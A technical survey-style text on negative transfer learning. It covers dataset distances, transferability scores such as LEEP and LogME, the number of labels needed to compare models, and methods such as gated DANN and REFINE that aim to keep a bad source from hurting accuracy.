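A practitioner can measure the negative transfer gap by training with and without the source, but this takes computing time and enough target labels to tell the two models apart. Other methods estimate the outcome with less computation, either by comparing the source and target datasets or by running the target examples through a network already trained on the source.

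### Distances between datasets

Ben-David and colleagues estimated how far apart two types of product were by training a classifier to tell their reviews apart. To turn this into a number, one takes equal numbers of inputs from both datasets, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error rate ε on the rest. The estimated divergence is

2(1 − 2ε).

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = ½), 1.2 if it gets 20% wrong, and 2 if it makes no mistakes. You can compute the estimate even when task labels are scarce, because it doesn't use them.

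But the classifier will use any difference it can find, relevant or not. If one hospital's scanner prints a logo in the corner of every image, the estimate will be close to 2 even if the disease looks the same at both hospitals. The estimate also doesn't detect concept shift because it doesn't use the task labels, so two datasets with identical inputs and opposite labels have a divergence of 0.

Optimal transport gives another distance between two datasets. It matches the examples in one to those in the other so that the total distance between matched examples is as small as possible. This distance is usually measured between the inputs alone, but the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD), which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi introduced in 2020, also includes the labels. For a picture of a mug and a picture of a cup, OTDD combines the distance between the two pictures with the distance between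 the two classes, which is itself an optimal-transport distance between all the mug pictures and all the cup pictures.

OTDD can therefore compare datasets whose classes have different names. However, it also gives a distance of zero between a two-class dataset and a copy with the labels swapped, because each class has an exact counterpart under the other name. A classifier trained on the two datasets pooled together could not learn to tell the classes apart, because every example would appear once with each label.

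In *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) tested such distances on simulated classification tasks with 200 source and 200 target examples. They made the source steadily less similar to the target and checked whether each distance grew as well. In the table, 1 means the distance ranks the sources perfectly by their true similarity to the target, and 0 means it is unrelated to that similarity.

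| Simulated task | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Optimal transport, inputs only | OTDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Probit regression | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mixture of two populations | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Four classes | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The zeros come from tasks where the labeling rule changed but the input distribution did not. OTDD did very well on two tasks and failed on three. All three failures were on two-class tasks, so a likely cause is that OTDD gives the same distance when the labels are swapped.

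### When the more similar source is worse

The solvable models included a distant source that transfers perfectly through frozen features. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch between distance and transfer in language models. The study crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two ways of solving problems: finding a quantity that stays the same as the situation changes, and counting the same collection twice. This gave four sets of 500 problems with worked solutions.

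Each set served as the target in turn. One source used the target's solution method but covered the other topic, while another covered the target's topic but used the other method. Every set was used in each role once, so a source that was better or easier than the rest could not explain the average result.

Goudarzi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 450 problems from one source at a time. The source with the same method as the target gave higher accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and target, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the same-method source again gave higher accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points.

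In wording, however, the same-topic source problems were closer to the targets than the same-method ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a target problem and its nearest source problem was 0.739 for the same topic and 0.705 for the same method. The difference was larger in the repeat, at 0.727 against 0.544. These measures have the same weakness as a distance that ignores labels, because they compare only the problem statements, while the method appears in the worked solutions.

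Training on the same topic also lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 32.6% to 26.3%, which is negative transfer, but raised the accuracy of the other four models. Any distance between the datasets is the same for all five models, so it could not have predicted both results. Starting accuracy probably explains much of the difference. The other four models started at 2% or less, and some of their improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer.

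A language model wrote the problems, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only those that the model naturally solved by the intended method. Real collections of problems are messier, so matching the method may help less there.

### Scores from a pretrained network

A transferability score takes the network into account as well as the data. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed one that needs no training on the target. One runs each target input xᵢ through the source network and records q(z | xᵢ), the probability that the network assigns to each source label z. One then estimates P(y | z), which is how often target label y goes with source label z. To do so, one adds up q(z | xᵢ) over the target examples labelled y and divides by the same sum over all target examples. The score is

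LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) q(z | xᵢ) ].

This is the average log-probability of the correct target label when guessed from the network's source labels alone. The highest possible value is 0.

Suppose the target task is to tell wolves from lions, with equally many pictures of each, and the source network was trained only on dogs and cats. If it gives every wolf a 90% probability of being a dog and every lion a 90% probability of being a cat, then P(wolf | dog) = P(lion | cat) = 0.9. The predicted probability of the correct label is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so LEEP is log 0.82, or −0.20. If the network instead gives every picture a 50% probability of being a dog and 50% of being a cat, LEEP is log 0.5, or −0.69, which is no better than chance.

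With very few labels, LEEP can be far too optimistic. *PACTran* (2022) points out that LEEP estimates P(y | z) and measures the fit on the same examples, so it behaves more like training error than like error on new data. For example, if there are five target classes with one picture each, and the network confidently assigns each picture a different source label, then every relevant P(y | z) is 1 and LEEP is 0, the best possible score. This is true even if the network would assign a second picture of the same class a different source label.

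*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by working with the network's features. It puts a linear model on top of the frozen features and averages the probability of the target labels over all the linear model's possible weights, instead of using only the best-fitting weights. A network whose features fit the labels only with a few finely tuned weights therefore gets a lower score.

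### How well the scores rank sources

Researchers usually test these scores by using them to rank several networks, then comparing that ranking with the networks' true ranking after fine-tuning. Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a value of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order. Many tests use a weighted version that gives more importance to the best networks.

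Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the most common benchmark, in which scores are used to rank 11 networks pretrained on ImageNet. LogME had an average weighted tau of 0.57 over six sets of photographs. NLEEP, a variant of LEEP that does not need the source network's own labels, had 0.55. A fixed list that put larger networks first and ignored the target data had 0.91. They designed the list to exploit the known dominance of large networks, so it might not do as well elsewhere, but its result shows that the benchmark does little to test whether a score can match a network to a target. After they removed the larger versions of the same designs, every score fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets.

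Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, varied the pretraining data. LogME averaged 0.53 for networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.21 to 0.40 for those pretrained on four smaller datasets. Their own score, which needs no target labels, averaged 0.34 across the five sources, about the same as LogME's 0.36. LogME can do much better on a particular task. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), it reached a tau of about 0.83 on two sets of surgical videos, but another score, TransRate, tended to rank the better networks lower.

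Those tests mostly compare network designs, but someone choosing a source wants to compare datasets. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) compares source datasets for 11 medical targets. LEEP and NLEEP ranked the sources better than some newer, more elaborate scores, but the differences between LEEP, NLEEP, LogME and the paper's own score were not statistically significant.

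In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) used seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, to rank source datasets for eight medical targets, with the same network design throughout. Agreement with the true rankings was low for every target, even when the scores were computed from all the target training data.

With few labels, the rankings also depended heavily on which images were labelled. For breast ultrasound, Claßen and colleagues drew five random subsets of about 27 labelled images. LogME ranked a source of blood-cell images first in four of the subsets and last in the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last in all five. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, this source was third of 12 by AUC. The true ranking also varied when they fine-tuned on only 27 images, with the same source coming sixth on one subset and tenth on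 another.

Even a perfect ranking of sources would not show whether the best one is worth using, because it leaves out the target-only baseline. Claßen and colleagues note that on three sets of organ scans, published networks trained only on the target slightly outperformed every network they had fine-tuned from a source, although the training procedures differed. If the baseline is a pretrained network, one can score it alongside the sources and see which scores highest, but this comparison is only as reliable as the rankings.

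### Trying both options on held-out labels

The direct approach is to train both models and compare them on target labels that neither has used. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on a share p of the items, and that their true accuracies differ by δ. With n test items, the standard error of the measured difference is

√[(p − δ²)/n].

Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. In Karania and Maul's test on satellite images with one label per class, about 10% of items were of this kind (p), and the models' accuracy differed by about 2 points (δ). With those values, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points with 50 test labels and 1 point with 1,000, so it takes about 1,000 test labels for the difference to equal two standard errors.

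| True difference in accuracy | Labels needed if p = 10% | If p = 20% | If p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 156 | 316 | 476 |
| 10 points | 36 | 76 | 116 |

Even these numbers understate how many labels you need. With 1,000 labels and a true difference of 2 points, the measured difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes nearly 2,000 labels.

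With 50 labels and two models that disagree on 10% of items (p = 10%), the comparison depends on about five items. If the true difference is 2 points, the better model wins 59% of the time, the two tie 17% of the time, and the worse model wins the rest. The test is therefore least reliable when labels are scarce, which is also when a source can make the most difference. A few dozen labels may still be enough to detect a serious loss, such as 10 points.

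Labels held out for testing cannot be used for training. Someone with 100 labels who holds out half measures the negative transfer gap at 50 training labels. The target-only model is weaker with 50 labels, so the source usually looks better than it would with 100. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, leaves more labels for training in each round, but the total number of labels still limits the precision of the estimate.

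### Similarity measured by performance

Sun and colleagues build a similarity measure out of such tests. Their cross-learning score, which they first released in 2025, applies each domain's model to the other domain:

score = ½ [(source model's error on the target − target model's error on the target) + (target model's error on the source − source model's error on the source)].

For two linear rules at an angle θ, with no noise and the same uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, the ideal score is θ/180°. It is 0 for identical rules, one third at 60 degrees and 1 for opposite rules, so a source with swapped labels is scored as maximally different. The score ranked the sources perfectly in all the simulations where the distances had mixed results. This is limited evidence, because in most of those simulations the true similarity was the angle between the rules, which the score is almost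 designed to measure.

Sun and colleagues predict positive transfer when the score is zero or below and negative transfer when it is above about 3.7 standard errors of the baseline error. They call scores in between ambiguous. They tested this on predicting deaths after intensive care, comparing one target hospital with ten source hospitals. Six sources scored as positive and four as ambiguous. Pooling reduced the error with all six positive sources and with three of the ambiguous ones. But TrAdaBoost, which reweights the source examples during training, increased the error with four of the six positive sources, so whether a source helped again depended on the method as well as the data.

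They also tried three sources for telling dogs from wolves in photographs. The score correctly predicted that pictures of cats and dogs, and of horses and camels, would hurt. It was ambiguous for another collection of dogs and wolves, although that collection reduced the target error by 5%. The score gives equal weight to both directions of transfer, and transfer in the opposite direction had hurt.

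This symmetry is a particular problem when target labels are scarce. Suppose the two domains are identical, but the source model has 10% error and the target model, trained on far fewer labels, has 25%. The score is ½[(10 − 25) + (25 − 10)] = 0, the same as if both models had plenty of data. The first term alone, 10 − 25 = −15 points, correctly shows that the source would be very valuable. Sun and colleagues allow unequal weights, and someone who cares only about the target should put all the weight on that term.

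### The cost of not knowing the shift

A learner that does not know the shift has to infer it from the samples. Hanneke and Kpotufe's earlier method shows that, with a single family of models, such a learner need not do much worse than one that knows the shift. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) proves that it can do arbitrarily worse when it also has to choose between families, such as neural networks of increasing width.

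The same source can be more informative for one model family than for another. A narrow network may need to find only one boundary, with many source examples nearby, while a wider network may also need to find one with very few. The transfer exponent, which determines how many target examples the source is worth, can therefore differ between families.

The proof uses two families whose exponents can differ by any amount. Suppose the exponents are 1 and 3, and there are a million source examples and at most nine target labels. Ignoring constants, a learner that knows which family has exponent 1 can achieve an error of about one in a million. Without that knowledge, no method can guarantee an error below about one in a hundred. The two families differ only in small regions that neither sample is likely to contain, so the data provide almost no information about which family transfers better.

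Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a learner without this knowledge can still do about as well as it would with the target data alone or with the smallest family that contains the best source classifier, whichever is better. But it may lose the extra benefit of a family that transfers better.

Their method, like Hanneke and Kpotufe's earlier one, keeps the source-trained classifier unless the target-trained one does clearly better. Theirs compares the two on held-out target labels. The required margin grows with the square root of the share of items on which the classifiers disagree. With 50 test labels, 10% disagreement and 95% confidence, the main part of the margin is about 12 points. Two classifiers that disagree on 10% of items cannot differ in accuracy by more than 10 points, so the rule would keep the source-trained one whatever the test results. This doesn't contradict the method's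 guarantee, which ignores constant factors, but the guarantee would not protect someone with 50 labels.

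## Can a method guarantee that borrowing does no harm?

Target labels are often too scarce to show whether a source will hurt, so some methods try to limit the damage a bad source can do. They filter the source examples, give the model a way to ignore the source, or train several models and keep the best. These methods often reduce harm in experiments, but their theorems give a much weaker guarantee than "no harm" when the target sample is small.

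### Filtering the source examples

In their 2018 experiments, Wang and colleagues added a filter called a discriminator gate to DANN and five other deep transfer methods. It gives each source example its own weight. The ideal weight for a picture x with label y is

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y),

which is how common the pair is in the target relative to the source. If every kind of target example also occurs in the source, the weighted source loss equals the target loss on average.

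Nobody knows these probabilities, so a discriminator estimates their ratio. It takes a picture's features and label and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair comes from the target. If it sees both domains equally often, a perfect discriminator outputs P_T/(P_T + P_S), so the weight P_T/P_S equals D/(1 − D). A pair that is four times as common in the source as in the target has D = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. A mug labeled "stapler" should get a weight near zero, because that pair almost never occurs in the target.

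The table shows results with Amazon's pictures as the source and DSLR pictures as the target. A positive gap means the source lowered accuracy.

| Labels per class | Corruption rate | DANN | Gated DANN | Gap without gate | Gap with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 78.6% | 85.1% | −28.4 | −34.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 32.3% | 49.1% | +18.4 | +1.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 80.6% | +28.4 | −0.9 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 84.5% | 93.2% | +4.6 | −4.1 |
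| 4.0 | 0.9 | 65.4% | 89.8% | +23.2 | −1.2 |

The gate removed almost all of the harm, but a small loss remained with 0.8 labels per class and heavy corruption. Some classes in that setting had no labelled target picture, so the discriminator was never trained on a target pair with those labels. With no target labels, the gate changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

In the wider test of six deep methods on eight tasks, the source lowered accuracy in 35 combinations of method and task without the gate, and in four with it. Those four losses were 0.2 to 0.8 points.

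With 70% corruption and 2.4 labels per class, DANN with only the weights added reached 76.3%, still below the target-only baseline's 79.5%. The full method also trains the features so that source and target pictures are hard to tell apart even when the discriminator is given their labels, and it reached 82.5%.

The gate can also miss much of the benefit a source could provide. With 30% corruption and 0.8 labels per class, Wang and colleagues compared it with an ideal filter that was given a list of exactly which source examples they had damaged. The baseline scored 50.1%, the gated method 60.7% and the ideal filter 85.4%, so the gate captured less than a third of the possible gain. With 70% corruption, the gate did as well as the ideal filter, perhaps because damaged pictures still contain some useful information.

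In *Best-Effort Adaptation*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) derive a bound on the target error that holds for any fixed set of example weights. When the weights sum to one, the penalty for shift is the total weight on the source multiplied by a measure of how different the domains are. The penalty for sampling error depends on the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one example carries half of the total weight, the effective sample size is below four, however many other examples there are.

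With an effective sample size of 50 and 95% confidence, one part of the sampling penalty alone adds 17 percentage points to the bound. Such a loose bound can help choose weights, but it cannot guarantee that a source is harmless. Awasthi and colleagues designed their method for a moderate number of target labels rather than a handful.

### Giving the model a way around the source

A gate needs the source data, which people who download a pretrained network often do not have. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a method called REFINE that needs only the network. They freeze it and take the features f(x) from its last hidden layer. A second network, h(x), learns from the target examples, and a final linear layer combines the two. In the simplest case, the prediction is

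v · f(x) + u h(x),

where training on the target sets the weights v and u along with h. If the source features are useless, v can shrink towards zero and h can learn the whole task. If they are good, h only has to learn what they miss.

The table compares REFINE with training from scratch, a linear probe and the gated version of DANN. In the two rows with wrong labels, the source and target data both come from CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues randomly replaced some of the source labels.

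| Source and target | Target labels per class | From scratch | Linear probe | Gated DANN | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 400 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 40 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 400 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 47.7% | 53.4% |
| Book to kitchenware reviews | 200 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong source labels | 400 | 56.1% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
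| CIFAR-10, 80% wrong source labels | 400 | 56.6% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 56.6% |

When 80% of the labels were wrong, the linear probe collapsed, while REFINE matched training from scratch. The source was still useful when 40% were wrong, and REFINE kept the whole benefit.

REFINE did not always prevent negative transfer, despite the paper's title. It lost 2.2 points when transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, several times the spread between runs. In another test, Xu and colleagues swapped labels between related CIFAR-100 classes and added noise to the images. REFINE with transformers scored 14.9% on this test, compared with 16.2% for training from scratch. It also lost 1.8 points on a table of credit records with 100 target labels per class and 80% of source labels wrong, though pooling lost 14 points.

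The gate did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Wang and colleagues started their networks from ImageNet weights, whereas Xu and colleagues pretrained theirs on the damaged source. This may explain the difference, because giving a bad example less weight later does not undo what the network has already learned from it.

REFINE can also help when the source network lacks a whole type of input. scGPT was pretrained on the gene activity of individual cells, without their positions in the tissue. Xu and colleagues used it to identify regions of a lymph node from 1,000 labelled cells. The linear probe and a small trainable adapter scored between 0.24 and 0.29 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A network trained from scratch on the cells' positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52.

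When the source is good, a cautious method can miss some of its benefit. In one test with transformers, training from scratch reached 44.4%, gated DANN 47.8% and REFINE only 44.9%. On tabular census data with correct labels, pooling raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.1%, while REFINE reached 82.1%.

### What the REFINE theorem covers

Xu and colleagues prove that REFINE's error shrinks at least as fast as that of training from scratch, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose there are n target examples with d inputs each, and the target function has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. In the worst case, the error of training from scratch shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For REFINE with p source features, the bound is of the order of

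n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n.

The bound improves if the size of h is matched to ρ, which measures how much of the target function the source features miss. The first term is then multiplied by ρ^(2d/(2β+d)). With d = 5 and β = 2.5, the bound becomes ρ/√n + p/n, so a source with half the ρ halves the first term.

The theorem covers regression with squared error and normally distributed noise. It assumes that the inputs fill a cube, that the part of the target function the source features miss is smooth, that the size of h grows with n in a prescribed way, and that training finds the best possible fit. The no-harm result applies to all target functions that some combination of the source features approximates to within a fixed distance, where the distance counts derivatives as well as values. It compares REFINE's worst case in this class with the worst cases for training from scratch and for a linear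 probe, so training from scratch may still do better on a particular target.

The term p/n is large when labels are scarce. The pretrained image network has 2,560 features in its last hidden layer, so p/n is 25.6 in an experiment with 100 labelled digits. In the theorem's setting, the target function lies between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero gives an excess error of at most 1. The bound is therefore uninformative with 100 labels. With the 4,000 labels of the CIFAR tests, p/n is still 0.64, before any constants.

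A second theorem applies to each fixed target function rather than to the worst one. It bounds REFINE's error by the error of the better alternative plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as n grows. At any given sample size, this remainder could be larger than the error of either alternative.

### Choosing sources and stopping in time

With several sources, a learner can try to leave out the bad ones. Trans-Lasso, which Li, Cai and Li introduced in 2020 for linear regression with many features, estimates how far each source's weights are from the target's. It ranks the sources by this distance and fits a series of models that use no source, the closest one, the closest two, and so on. It then uses held-out target examples to set how much each model contributes to the final prediction. The method works best if the useful sources differ from the target in only a few weights, because a small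 target sample is then enough to correct those weights.

*Sufficiency-principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (2025) also averages models and does not require knowing beforehand which sources are useful. Its results on the distribution of the final estimate hold only as samples become large.

Yang and colleagues also added source data in steps and stopped when performance dropped. This approach suits cases where error first falls and then rises as source data is added, but a drop in the score on a small validation set may just be noise.

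Cherkaoui and colleagues replace the validation score with a formula. At each step, their method estimates how much adding a block of examples from one of the sources would reduce the target error. The estimate uses the difference between the fitted source and target weights, after subtracting the part that noise alone would produce. In regression, the formula needs held-out target inputs but not their labels. The method adds the block only if it passes a statistical test. They prove that this gives positive transfer with high probability for penalised linear models, and they report consistent gains on simulated and real data.

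Another option is to keep every source and use the target data to correct for the bad ones. Xu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into eight source sets and, in one test, corrupted half of the labels. A classifier on the joined features of all eight source networks reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for training from scratch. Adding a network trained on the target, as REFINE does, raised accuracy to 52.5%.

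### Fine-tuning from several starting points

*When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) starts from the idea that a shift can have a simple cause even if it affects every input. For example, a new scanner may change thousands of pixel values through a few settings. Source data and unlabelled target data can then show the directions in which the model may need to change, and the few target labels only have to determine how far to change it.

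In one of their examples with three features, adapting the source model without target labels gives weights of (47, 59, 71)/272, while the best target weights are (68, 68, 68)/272. The difference is proportional to (7, 3, −1). Unlabelled data can identify this direction, so the labels are needed only to estimate how far to move along it, which is one number instead of three. With 100 features and five directions of change, the error due to scarce target labels scales like 5/n instead of 100/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

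The right starting point depends on the kind of shift. Ha and Chen analyse disturbances that affect many features at once, changes in a few of the links between features, and changes in how the label affects the features. Practitioners rarely know which applies, so Ha and Chen propose training a model for each case, fine-tuning each on the labelled target data, and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out labelled target examples. With M sources, this gives 2M + 1 candidates.

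They prove that the chosen model does almost as well as the correct candidate. The extra error is at most of the order of √(log M / n_val), where n_val is the number of validation labels, so adding more sources increases this bound only slightly. But choosing a model could still add more error than fitting it. With five sources and 50 validation labels, the selection term is 0.18, whereas the fine-tuning term for five directions and 100 labels is 0.05, ignoring constants in both.

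The theorem also requires at least one candidate to match the true shift. None of the candidates is a target-only model, so if all the assumed shifts are wrong, every candidate may do worse than a model trained on the target labels alone. Lin and Li include a target-only model among their candidates and prove that the model they select is worse than this fallback by at most roughly the uncertainty of the validation step. As the calculation for held-out labels showed, this uncertainty is large with 50 labels.

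### The price of a guarantee

For a single average, such as a clinic's mean blood pressure, the only method guaranteed to do no harm is to ignore the source. Stein's result that no method can beat the target-only average at every offset also implies that any method that does better at one offset does worse at another.

A clinic could tolerate a small risk of harm. Suppose the source data are unlimited, so pooling hurts when the true offset exceeds one standard error of the target average. To keep the chance of accepting a harmful source at 5% or less, the clinic can pool only when the two averages differ by less than about a tenth of a standard error. It would then reject a source identical to the target 92% of the time. Measuring more patients does not change this percentage, because the breakeven offset shrinks along with the standard error.

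The test is much more useful when there are many quantities to estimate and only their total error counts. With ten averages, the same 5% rule accepts a source identical to the target about half the time, and with 100 averages it almost always does. This is because the total offset is easier to estimate, relative to the breakeven offset, when it is spread over many quantities. However, borrowing can still make the estimate of any individual average worse.

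Validation also takes labels away from training. One algorithm in *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* (2026) splits the target data in half before combining a source-based estimate with a target-only one. If the error falls like 1/n, where n is the number of labels, halving the labels doubles it. In *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets* (2026), validation adds an error of order 1/√n, and the proof that transfer helps excludes cases where the target-only error falls faster than that. With 100 labels, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01. These rates are upper bounds without constants, so the actual increase in error may be much smaller.

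A stronger guarantee is possible for estimating an average when there are also many unlabelled target inputs. Suppose a clinic has measured the blood pressure of a few patients and has a source-trained model that predicts it for everyone. It can use the estimate

average measurement + λ × (average prediction for all patients − average prediction for measured patients).

For any fixed λ, this estimate is right on average even if the model is badly wrong, because the model's errors cancel. Setting λ to zero ignores the model, so the best λ cannot give a higher variance than ignoring it would. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) proves a no-harm result of this kind for predictions first adjusted to the target.

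But the best λ depends on unknown properties of the target population. If the clinic fits λ to the same ten measurements and everything follows a normal distribution, a useless model raises the variance by 14%. To break even, the model needs a correlation of at least 0.35 with the true values.

Other guarantees use a different baseline or rely on strong assumptions. A 2020 survey of about fifty approaches by Zhang and colleagues lists only six designed to guarantee safe transfer. One of them adapts a face detector so that it is never worse than the source detector, but a detector trained only on target data could still beat both. Another, SAFEW, maximises the smallest possible gain over the target-only model. That gain cannot be negative, because the method could always return the target-only model. However, the calculation assumes that the ideal target model is a weighted average of the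 source models.

### Tests with one to ten labels per class

The gate has the most direct evidence at these label counts. Wang and colleagues tested it with averages of 0.8, 2.4 and 4 labels per class on Office-31, and with at most three labels per class on all eight tasks. These tests date from 2018 and mostly used artificial damage.

Xu and colleagues tested REFINE on transfer from one collection of handwritten digits to another, with about ten labels per class. REFINE reached 70.0%, a linear probe 67.0%, training from scratch 62.1% and gated DANN 52.2%. The result for training from scratch varied by 8.8 points between runs, so the size of REFINE's lead is uncertain. The source was also helpful, so this test provides little evidence about protection from a bad source. The image and text tests in which the linear probe did clearly worse than training from scratch had at least 40 labels per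 class. With five labels per class, h might learn too little to replace bad source features.

Yang and colleagues' analysis of stepwise addition, Lin and Li's guarantee and Ha and Chen's theory all concern regression, which has no classes. None of these studies compares the gate, REFINE and stepwise addition on the same harmful source with one to ten labels per class.
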